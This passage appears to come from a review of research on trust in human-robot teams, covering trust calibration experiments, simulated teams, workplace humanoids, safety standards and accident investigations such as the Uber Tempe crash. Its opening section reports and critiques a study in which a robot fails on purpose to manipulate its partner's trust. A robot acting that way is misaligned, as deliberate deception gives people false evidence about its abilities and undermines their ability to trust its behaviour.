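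Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in for the glass, because 0.12 × 7.8 is slightly more than 0.9.

A robot that maximises trust goes for the glass first, when its partner's trust is lowest. The partner is then likely to step in before seeing it fail, and has less trust to lose if it does fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs with no human participants, this robot averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised points. The gap is about the value of one bottle, so the comparison shows that the two aims differ but not that the difference is usually large.

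Dropping a bottle on purpose can be seen as manipulation, because it gives the person false evidence about what the robot can do. The best defence is that it helps the team by preventing a broken glass, and that Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak. A robot that can speak would do better to tell its partner that it usually drops wine glasses.

Starting with the bottles is less objectionable than failing on purpose, because the robot really can pick them up and could announce its reason without spoiling the effect. Deliberate failure works only while the partner doesn't know it is deliberate. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, but a robot that fails on purpose gives people a reason to expect deception, which would make even its genuine failures hard to interpret.

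The method also makes trust less accurate for the bottles. It represents trust as one number for the whole robot, so it can make people cautious about the glass only by making them cautious about everything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modelling trust separately for each ability could be more accurate. A robot with such a model could correct its partner's opinion about the glass without changing their opinion about the bottles.

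### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt advise that people take more control when they trust a robot too little. This is part of what they call trust satisficing, which aims to keep each person's trust sufficient for the task rather than as high as possible.

Chen and colleagues' scoring shows how taking more control can make up for missing trust. A person needs to believe that the robot has at least a 75% chance of success before letting it take the glass. Suppose the robot's real chance is 90%, but the person thinks it is 70%. The robot could demonstrate its skill until the person's estimate rises. Or the person could take over part of the movement and guide the arm low over a cushion, so that a drop loses 4 points instead of 9. The break-even point then falls to 57%, and the person can reasonably go ahead without trusting the robot any more than before.

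In Webb and Hunt's rescue-team example, an unreliable drone near civilians should hand control to a person, while a slow rover mapping an empty building can work by itself. However, lowering the drone's autonomy requires someone who can fly it and takes up the operator's time, and the operator may be busiest when trust is lowest.

Webb and Hunt want the robot to estimate trust throughout a mission without interrupting people with questions. It would look for signs such as people giving it fewer tasks, overriding it more often or keeping further away. Each of these can have causes other than a loss of trust. A firefighter may keep away from a robot because the floor beside it is unsafe, and an apology from the robot would then be a needless distraction. Webb and Hunt therefore propose combining several signs, but they say the evidence for such measures needs strengthening.

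Requiring a minimum level of trust also does not prevent overtrust. If a partner thinks that the clumsy robot is 95% likely to pick up the glass safely, their trust exceeds the minimum, but the glass will probably still break. For such cases, Webb and Hunt add "trust dampening", such as a timely warning that a task may be too hard for the robot. This requires that the robot can estimate its own limits or that someone else on the team knows them. Chen and colleagues' robot lowered trust by dropping bottles, and a warning is an honest way to do the same.

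### A simulated team that overtrusts its robots

Kalluri compared simulated teams of five people and five robots over about 33 hours of simulated work. Each person had a trust score from 0 to 100, which rose and fell as robots succeeded, failed and communicated. In the scenario with unreliable robots, people ended up with the highest trust and the team had the lowest task success. Kalluri calls this a dangerous case of overtrust.

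| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Resulting trust | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robots | 40% | 70 | 73 | 33% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 | 51% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61 | 51% |
| "Optimal" settings | 82% | 50 | 63 | 57% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 | 64% |

The unreliable robots ended with more trust largely because they started with more. Kalluri set initial trust at 70 for the unreliable robots and at 20 for the most reliable ones. Trust then rose by 3 points for the unreliable robots and by 18 for the most reliable ones, so people did respond to reliability. When Kalluri varied reliability alone, people trusted more reliable robots more, with a correlation of 0.59. A test of whether people trust unreliable robots more would have needed to start all scenarios from the same score.

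Trust rose even with robots that failed more often than they succeeded, which is still odd, especially because Kalluri made each failure count for more than a success. Kalluri attributes the rise to other parts of the model that build and repair trust. Whether real people would behave the same way depends on how realistic those parts are. The model matched only four of the eight correlations from the 2021 meta-analysis that Kalluri used to check it.

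The simulation is more useful for working out what its assumptions imply. In Kalluri's model, how often robots communicated accounted for 20% of the variation in trust but only 1% of that in task success. If real teams are similar, a manager could make robots talk more, see trust scores rise and wrongly conclude that the team had improved. Researchers can test this with people by changing only how much the robot talks. Nayyar and colleagues' result with uninformative explanations suggests that the experiment is worth doing.

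### Staged danger and real danger

None of these experiments put anyone in serious danger. Losing nine points for a broken glass can teach people to weigh risks, but it does not frighten them. Morales, Carter and colleagues note in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* that little is known about how people react when a robot actually damages property or injures someone.

Fear could change the results in either direction, because a frightened person may follow the first clear signal they see or run for a door they already know. Wagner argues that a real emergency triggers a fight-or-flight response that affects people's decisions, so researchers cannot assume that calm participants will behave like real evacuees.

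According to Georgia Tech's account of the staged fire, people often stay put when an alarm sounds, and sometimes head for a familiar entrance rather than a nearby emergency exit. The 26 volunteers instead left promptly by an unfamiliar route because a robot pointed to it. Either the robot was remarkably persuasive or the volunteers acted this way because they were in an experiment, and the data don't show which.

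More realistic experiments are hard to run. People who believe a staged emergency is real may panic and hurt themselves, and those who realize it is staged give misleading data. On a campus, people also hear about the experiment within days. Wagner's group has turned to virtual reality as a compromise, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system the group was developing. Headsets can make smoke and flames more convincing, but participants still know they can take them off.

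The percentages from these experiments should not go into a building's safety plan. Even the comparisons may not carry over, since an earlier mistake reduced following in virtual evacuations but not in the smoky hallway. The staged fire does support the more limited conclusion that some people will follow a robot they have good reason to doubt, as also happens with automation in real crashes. Designers therefore cannot count on evacuees to notice that a robot is lost. A robot that detects it is lost should stop pointing and switch off its lights.

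## Field studies and interviews from workplaces

A nurse or warehouse worker may pass the same robot many times a shift for a year, while a volunteer in a staged fire meets the robot only once. Researchers can watch and interview these workers to learn what happens after the novelty wears off. Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, said in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) that data on how people and robots interact in real settings is very difficult to get. Much of the public information about working robots therefore comes from the companies that make or buy them.

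How much researchers can observe depends on how closely people and robots work together. They share a task if each has to respond to what the other is doing at that moment. They share a space if they work in the same area on separate jobs. Otherwise, a fence or a fixed distance keeps them apart.

### What robots near people do now

Humanoid robots in regular use have mostly worked apart from people. At a factory owned by the parts maker Schaeffler, an older model of Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. It cannot detect people, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, written before the newest model came out, reports that every humanoid the company had sent to customers worked behind barriers.

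In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if it has to. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Agility calls this cooperative safety, by which it means that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. A worker could walk past Digit 5 but could not help it lift a box.

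Agility has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If Diez meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

At the time of the launch, Agility had robots at nine customer sites and had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours are good evidence that Digit can move bins, but because the earlier models had to stay behind barriers, there is hardly any evidence of how people behave around it. The business is also still small. Agility had about $300 million in orders spread over several years, but its 2025 revenue was only $1.8 million.

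BMW has tested humanoids made by Figure AI at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The first, Figure 02, put sheet-metal parts in place for welding. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. The trial lasted 11 months, but 1,250 hours is only about 25 weeks of the robot's ten-hour shifts, so it was evidently not working for much of the trial.

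Just Auto reports that BMW chose its body shop for this trial because the area was already highly automated. That was a sensible place to start, but a robot that does well there may do worse in a department full of people.

The next model, Figure 03, works in logistics. Torka describes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* how it picks unsorted components out of containers and arranges them on a trolley. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly workers, who need the parts in the right order. The workers depend on the robot but do not have to coordinate with it from moment to moment. If it puts a part in the wrong slot, somebody may discover the mistake only at the assembly line, after the robot has moved on to another trolley.

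The humanoid robot Figure 03 uses a vision-language-action model to control its movements. In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a BMW spokesperson said that safety experts advise on clearances and spacing around the robot. The spokesperson added that BMW is still gathering experience and has not announced how many it might use. A BMW vice-president said in August that the humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Mercedes is testing humanoids on similar jobs, and Hyundai plans to have them organise parts for assembly workers.

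Some manufacturers doubt that a factory robot needs legs. GM is experimenting with collaborative robots that have arms and hands but do not walk. BMW Group planned to start a pilot at its Leipzig plant in summer 2026 in which AEON, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body, would help assemble batteries.

Hospital delivery robots carry medicines and supplies along corridors that staff and patients also use. A surgical robot works much more closely with a person, because the surgeon directs its instruments throughout the operation.

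| Robot | Work | Relation to people |
|---|---|---|
| Older Digit models | Move bins and baskets | Apart, behind barriers |
| Digit 5 | Loads machines and sorts parts | Shared space, at a distance |
| Figure 03 at BMW | Fills trolleys for assembly workers | Linked jobs, done at different times |
| Hospital delivery robot | Carries supplies | Shared space |
| Arm at a workbench | Holds a part while a worker attaches another | Shared task |
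| Surgical robot | Moves instruments as the surgeon directs | Shared task |

The humanoids in the table need the least moment-to-moment coordination with people, even though they look most like human colleagues.

### How close a robot may come

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers how a company installs and uses it. The same arm may need different protection when holding a knife than when holding a sponge, so Part 2 emphasizes assessing the risks of each application.

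According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of Part 1 incorporated the requirements for collaborative applications from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also added cybersecurity requirements, which matter because an intruder who can change a robot's settings may be able to change its speed limit. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists a new method for testing the maximum force of the standard's Class I robots.

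One way to let people near a robot without a fence is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the robot has to stop before they can reach each other. In simplified form, the rule is

minimum distance = person's speed × time to stop + robot's travel in that time + margin

People are usually assumed to walk at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. In that half-second, the person covers 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3. With a margin of 0.2 metres for sensor errors, the robot must start responding when the person is 1.3 metres away. The table compares this with two other hypothetical cases.

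| | Time to stop | Person covers | Robot covers | Margin | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 0.2 m | 1.30 m |
| Same arm at 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m | 0.78 m |
| Walking robot that needs longer to stop safely | 1.5 s | 2.40 m | 0.60 m | 0.2 m | 3.20 m |

A robot arm that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working with the person much closer. In every row, most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so engineers gain more from a robot that stops quickly than from a more accurate sensor.

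The rule assumes that the person may walk straight at the robot at any moment. It does not rely on mutual predictability, unlike the drone that Fisac and colleagues programmed to forecast where people would go. This helps when forecasts fail, as they did when the person in that example walked round spilt coffee. But the rule is less cautious about speed, because it assumes that the person walks. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before the arm stopped, and the minimum distance would need to be 2 metres.

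The rule causes unnecessary stops. If people pass within 1.3 metres of an arm 36 times an hour, and each stop lasts ten seconds, the arm loses a tenth of its working time. Workers who know where the arm will move next can prevent many of these stops by walking round the area. Mutual predictability then makes the team more productive, but safety doesn't depend on it.

A worker cannot stay 1.3 metres away from a robot while attaching a part that it is holding. For shared tasks, engineers can use power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. The arm has to be light or slow, and the worker still has to anticipate its movements, since even a harmless bump can make them drop the part.

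### Robots that fall over when they stop

Both methods work best if a robot is safe once it stands still. An arm bolted to the floor usually is, but a two-legged robot can fall if it loses power. An earlier version of Agility's Digit had a safety controller outside its body and fell over if it lost contact with the controller. Agility then put a safety computer inside the robot and programmed the robot to come to a controlled stop before the power goes off.

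The separation formula also leaves out the hazard of a falling robot. Digit is about 1.75 metres tall, so it could fall on somebody more than a metre away without taking a step. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, noted that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. According to the ISO proposal, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the driverless truck standard excludes balancing robots, and the service robot standard does not apply to industrial sites.

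ISO lists the new standard as a committee draft, an early stage at which members comment on the text. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, said drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Digit 5 has therefore come out well before the rules for robots like it. Agility, which is helping to write those rules, knows the hazards better than most, but it also benefits if the final requirements suit its own design.

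The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A separate second part will cover installing these robots and fitting them into the work. Many questions about working near them belong there, such as where people should walk and who may restart a robot after it sits down.

### Remote help when a robot is stuck

A robot that works apart from people may still need human help. With remote assistance, the robot stops and sends its camera images to an operator, who may be in another city. The operator might mark which of two overlapping parcels to lift, and the robot then plans the movement itself. If this is not enough, the operator may steer the robot by teleoperation until it can continue.

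Designers of shared controllers have studied when a robot should ask for help, but in a workplace it also matters who answers and how soon. Plus One Robotics, which makes software for robots that pick up parcels, calls its remote helpers "crew chiefs" and has advertised that one can look after dozens of robots.

That ratio depends on how often the robots get stuck. Suppose each robot needs help at random times, after working for 20 minutes on average, and the help takes a minute on average. The table shows a standard queueing calculation for one operator.

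| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% of the time | about 40 seconds |
| 20 | 84% of the time | nearly 3 minutes |

Doubling the number of robots makes the wait more than four times as long, because requests increasingly arrive while the operator is helping another robot. An operator of 20 robots also has little time to learn what happened before each request, and may give a quick answer to the wrong problem.

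Companies publish few figures on how often people step in to help robots. In one of the better-known examples, Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting the company's robotaxis 2–4% of the time. City traffic is very different from a warehouse, so the number is a poor guide to how often a parcel robot needs help.

The totals that companies publish don't show how often people had to help the robots. The total for Figure 02, for example, was 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. If the robot had needed help with one part in a thousand, somebody would have had to step in about every 14 hours. At one part in a hundred, it would have been about every 83 minutes, and an employee would have had to stay nearby.

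A count of remote interventions would also leave out help from people on site. Agility gives its customers' staff a handheld control so they can intervene themselves. A worker who pushes a crooked bin back into reach every half-hour is doing part of the robot's job. An observer on the factory floor would notice this work, but it may not appear in the company's statistics or the worker's job description.

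### What operators lose track of

An operator who takes over a stuck robot first has to understand its situation. Researchers call this situational awareness, which means knowing what is going on, understanding what it means for the task and being able to anticipate what will happen next. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues interviewed people who repeatedly work with robots in disaster response, farming, manufacturing, mine inspection, surgery and crafts.

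CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the awareness a person needs and the awareness they have both change during a mission. It identifies five ways in which the two can fail to match. The table gives invented examples for somebody who operates a mine-inspection robot from the surface.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Latency | The operator learns that the robot has stopped two minutes after it happened |
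| Loss | The operator knew which tunnel the robot was in, but forgot while helping another robot |
| Inaccuracy | The operator thinks the robot is in the east tunnel when it is in the west one |
| Incompleteness | The operator can see that a wheel is stuck, but not that water is rising around it |
| Excess | The operator has to read forty routine messages to find the one about the wheel |

The consequences included late, missed and mistaken actions, confusion, and fatigue. The interviewees also described strategies for keeping up to date, some started by people and some by robots.

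A short experiment could easily miss these changes, because researchers usually decide in advance what participants need to know, and the session ends before anyone is tired or has two robots in trouble at once. But interviewees can describe only the gaps they eventually noticed. An operator who never found out that the robot was in the wrong tunnel cannot report the mistake. The interviews are therefore good evidence that all five problems occur, but they don't reliably show which is most common.

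### The same robot on different wards

Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi showed in *Robots in Organizations* (2008) how much people's response to a robot can depend on the work around it. They observed and interviewed staff at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on postpartum units, which care for mothers after birth, fitted the robot into their routine and social life. Staff on medical units resisted it and found it disruptive to their work.

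The units used the same robot but treated different kinds of patients, which affected almost everything else. Staff on the medical units could tolerate fewer interruptions. Their corridors were busier and more cluttered, so the robot broke down on its way more often. They also felt that using the robot was more trouble than it was worth.

An experiment on only one kind of unit could have given a clear but misleading answer about whether nurses accept delivery robots. Mutlu and Forlizzi could see the pattern because the robot travelled between units over a long period, and because they studied workload and corridors as well as opinions. A trust questionnaire would have shown that the medical staff were less satisfied, but probably not that a trolley parked in the corridor was part of the reason.

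Workload, clutter and patients' needs all varied together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed, or whether clearing the corridors would have changed people's minds. It also covers only one hospital. Delivery robots now navigate better than they did in 2008, which should reduce breakdowns in cluttered corridors but does not help a nurse who has to leave a sick patient to unload a delivery.

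### Working beside a robot every day

For *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-worker in Industrial Settings* (2015), Sauppé and Mutlu visited three manufacturing sites that used Baxter, a two-armed robot with a pair of eyes on a screen. Workers treated the robot as a social entity and relied on cues to understand what it was about to do. They needed to be able to read these cues to feel safe near it.

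The safety standards leave this out. An arm that meets every force limit may still make a worker flinch if they can't tell where it will go next. A worker who flinches all day is likely to work more slowly or stand further away, so mutual predictability matters for comfort even where safety doesn't depend on it. This also supports Agility's decision to have Digit 5 signal before it moves, although only observation on site can show whether people still notice the signals after a month.

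Researchers can study only the workplaces that let them in, and managers are more likely to welcome visitors to a successful installation than to one the staff have abandoned. Workers may be careful about criticising a robot their employer has just paid for, and those who disliked it most may have changed jobs. Long observation helps, because an observer can see a worker avoid a robot they praised in an interview, but it can't show what happened at sites that refused access.

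### Would a good team want a robot?

In many workplaces, people have worked together for years before a robot arrives. In *Opening Psychosocial Discussions on Multi-Human-Robot Work Teams*, Nenna, Nannetti and Gamberini (2026) ask whether teams that work well together are more willing to accept a robot. They ran their study in a simulated factory at the University of Padua.

Eighteen young adults worked in groups of three. Each person tightened screws, assembled a spiral or filled a grid according to rules, and the group then combined the pieces into a tower. After each of nine rounds, they rated how collaborative the work had felt. After about 70 minutes, the researchers told them to imagine that a robot would join the team and could do any of the three jobs. The participants then rated how uncomfortable they would feel and whether the robot would reduce the value of their role.

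Nenna and colleagues' main conclusion is that people who had experienced more collaboration were warier of the robot. They suggest that these people had more to lose if a newcomer disrupted the team. This is plausible and would be a useful warning for managers who plan to try a robot with their best team first.

However, the paper contradicts itself on this point. In one part of the results, lower ratings of collaboration predict more discomfort and a greater sense of threat. A few lines later, and again in the discussion, higher ratings predict both. The study cannot support either statement until the researchers correct one of them.

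Other results are less ambiguous. People with negative attitudes to robots expected more discomfort and more threat to their role. People with cooperative personalities expected less threat; this trait is distinct from how well their group had worked together. But these results come from only six teams, and differences between the teams accounted for about half of the variation in discomfort, so one unusually enthusiastic or suspicious team of three could have changed the results.

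No robot was present, so the answers are predictions about how people would feel. A worker may dread a robot but get used to it within a week, or look forward to it but later tire of clearing its jams. To check these predictions, researchers would have to question established teams before a robot arrives and again several months later. The participants also had no say in whether the robot joined them, and Nenna and colleagues point out that people might react differently if they had a choice.

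## Accident investigations

After a serious accident, investigators can check people's accounts against the machine's records. The most useful accidents for understanding teamwork are those in which the machine largely worked as designed but the division of work between person and machine failed.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

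| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser scanner detects an unknown object; software assumes it is still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
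| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
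| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system reported no faults. Its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each of which it predicted would stay still or move along the next lane.

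Uber knew that people cross roads this way and trained its operators to watch for them. The operator was supposed to make up for this gap in the software, but the car did not alert her that it kept reclassifying something ahead.

Uber said it added the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. This was traded control without a handover signal, so the operator had to notice the emergency herself.

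Besides pausing before it braked, the software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it predicted the collision. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. At the full braking rate that police measured for that road, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres, plus a little more while the brakes took hold. Removing the pause would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed the limits.

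The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradict this, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails.

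Several of Uber's decisions had made the operator's attention more important. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It rarely reviewed recordings from the camera that faced the operator, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and kept Volvo's system on.

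### Autopilot and what drivers expected

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), about half were unrelated to its concerns or had too little data. The other 467 fell into three groups:

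| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| Tesla left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |
| Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

Misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which encouraged confidence, but its checks on the driver's attention were weak. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer.

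The 111 unintentional switch-offs are a different problem from inattention. A driver can hold the wheel and watch the road but still believe the car is steering after it has stopped doing so, which engineers call mode confusion. Better monitoring of the driver's eyes would not correct this, but a clearer signal that control has changed might.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update meant to strengthen warnings and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to check whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the update was opt-in and easy for owners to reverse. The crash count alone cannot show whether the update helped, because it leaves out how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly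 Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated nearly 99% of the cars by the end of 2025, but not whether their drivers paid more attention.

NHTSA has also been investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. In March 2026 it moved one investigation to a stage that can precede a recall. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns poor visibility and the effectiveness of warnings.

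### A driver whom the car rated attentive

Ford's BlueCruise lets people drive hands-free on certain mapped roads while a camera checks where they are looking. In February 2024, a Ford using it hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports where the Ford driver looked during the last five seconds before the crash.

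| Looking at | Console | Road | Console | Road | Console | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second. The monitoring system still rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, because every short glance at the road restarted the timer for the next warning. He had received two warnings in the previous half-minute, the second of them eight seconds before the crash. He had evidently looked up long enough to end each warning but had not gone back to watching the road.

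A week later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Ford's driver was probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tried this in a similar car, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. This crash is weaker evidence about the division of work, because alcohol had impaired the driver, who was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting cars go that fast under BlueCruise.

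### Deaths around industrial robots

Accidents with industrial robots often happen when production has stopped. When a line at an Alabama car parts factory stopped in 2016, a 20-year-old worker and her colleagues entered a robot's enclosure to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, found that the company had not used the procedures that prevent machines from starting during such work.

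*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these workers were doing maintenance. According to OSHA's technical manual, many robot accidents happen during programming, repair, testing or adjustment rather than normal operation.

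A fence protects people well as long as they stay outside it, but when a sensor fails, somebody has to go in. The worker thinks the robot has stopped, but it may move again as soon as the fault clears. Cutting the power and locking the switch removes the danger, but it takes time, and a stopped line puts workers under pressure to hurry.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what many of these accidents have in common. Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. Usually the person has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

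Automation makes both tasks harder. Bainbridge cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People also lose manual skills they do not use. Someone who has been running a process by hand knows its current state, but someone who steps in has to work it out first. They must do this just after the machine has failed, often when conditions are unusual and the task is harder than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

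The Tempe crash fits what this argument says about attention much better than what it says about lost skill. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. In the Autopilot crashes caused by mode confusion, the drivers did not realise that they had already taken over, which fits Bainbridge's point about knowing the current state.

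The Tempe operator broke the rules by watching a television show, but such behaviour is a predictable result of a job that requires constant attention and offers almost nothing to do. Uber had already caught other operators on their phones, and the NTSB cites many studies in which people did more things unrelated to driving when a car was partly driving itself than when they drove manually.

### Warnings, monitoring and emergency braking

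An earlier warning gives people more time, but they still need some of it to get ready. In a driving simulator, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice to take over before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally took over less well. The Tempe operator had 0.2 seconds' warning, while Volvo's simulations suggest that its standard warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

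Driver monitoring can detect that someone has stopped watching the road if it measures the right thing. The European safety rating programme Euro NCAP now rewards systems that warn drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and that reset only after the driver has looked at the road for two continuous seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so such a system would probably have given him another warning. But he had already received two, so it might not have prevented the crash.

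Drivers supervising an automated car can also crash while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a very reliable car on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Although the researchers had explained the car's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of the 76 hit the object while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it, an expectation that an eye-tracking camera cannot detect.

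Automatic emergency braking does not depend on the driver to react. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, its standard system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the others. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test by Thatcham Research, the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

Automatic emergency braking also has limits. Ford's did not activate in San Antonio, where the car was travelling well above the speeds used in standard tests. From September 2029, most new US cars will have to avoid a stationary car at up to 62 mph and at least start braking at higher speeds. The NTSB calculates that if the Ford had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit at about 39 mph instead of 74. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76%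 at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower.

Uber went back to two operators and added a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. When the NTSB published its report, the company was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. A good record there would have been weak evidence of how well these changes work on faster roads.

### Failures without the successful hours

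Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the investigation does not show how often operators had stepped in successfully. The set of 211 frontal Autopilot crashes likewise excludes drivers who braked in time.

The number of crashes reported depends on how companies learn of them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 reports to NHTSA about partly automated cars, about 85% of the total. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum. The NTSB therefore thinks companies probably report too few crashes, and comparing their totals does little to show which system is safer.

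Investigators also know the outcome when they look for causes. In some earlier crashes, the NTSB inferred inattention from drivers' failure to respond to an obvious hazard. That inference is often reasonable, but misplaced confidence, as in Victor and colleagues' experiment, can produce the same failure. Without data on where drivers were looking, an investigator cannot tell the two apart.

To find out whether partial automation makes driving safer overall, researchers have to compare all the crashes of similar cars with and without it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did this for Nissan and BMW models, and the NTSB reports that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than those with only warnings and emergency braking. The newest cars in the comparison were from 2019, so later systems may do better or worse.

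### How far cars resemble other robots

The findings about attention probably apply well beyond cars. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. Someone who approves a robot's grasps all day also has to stay alert for a rare mistake.

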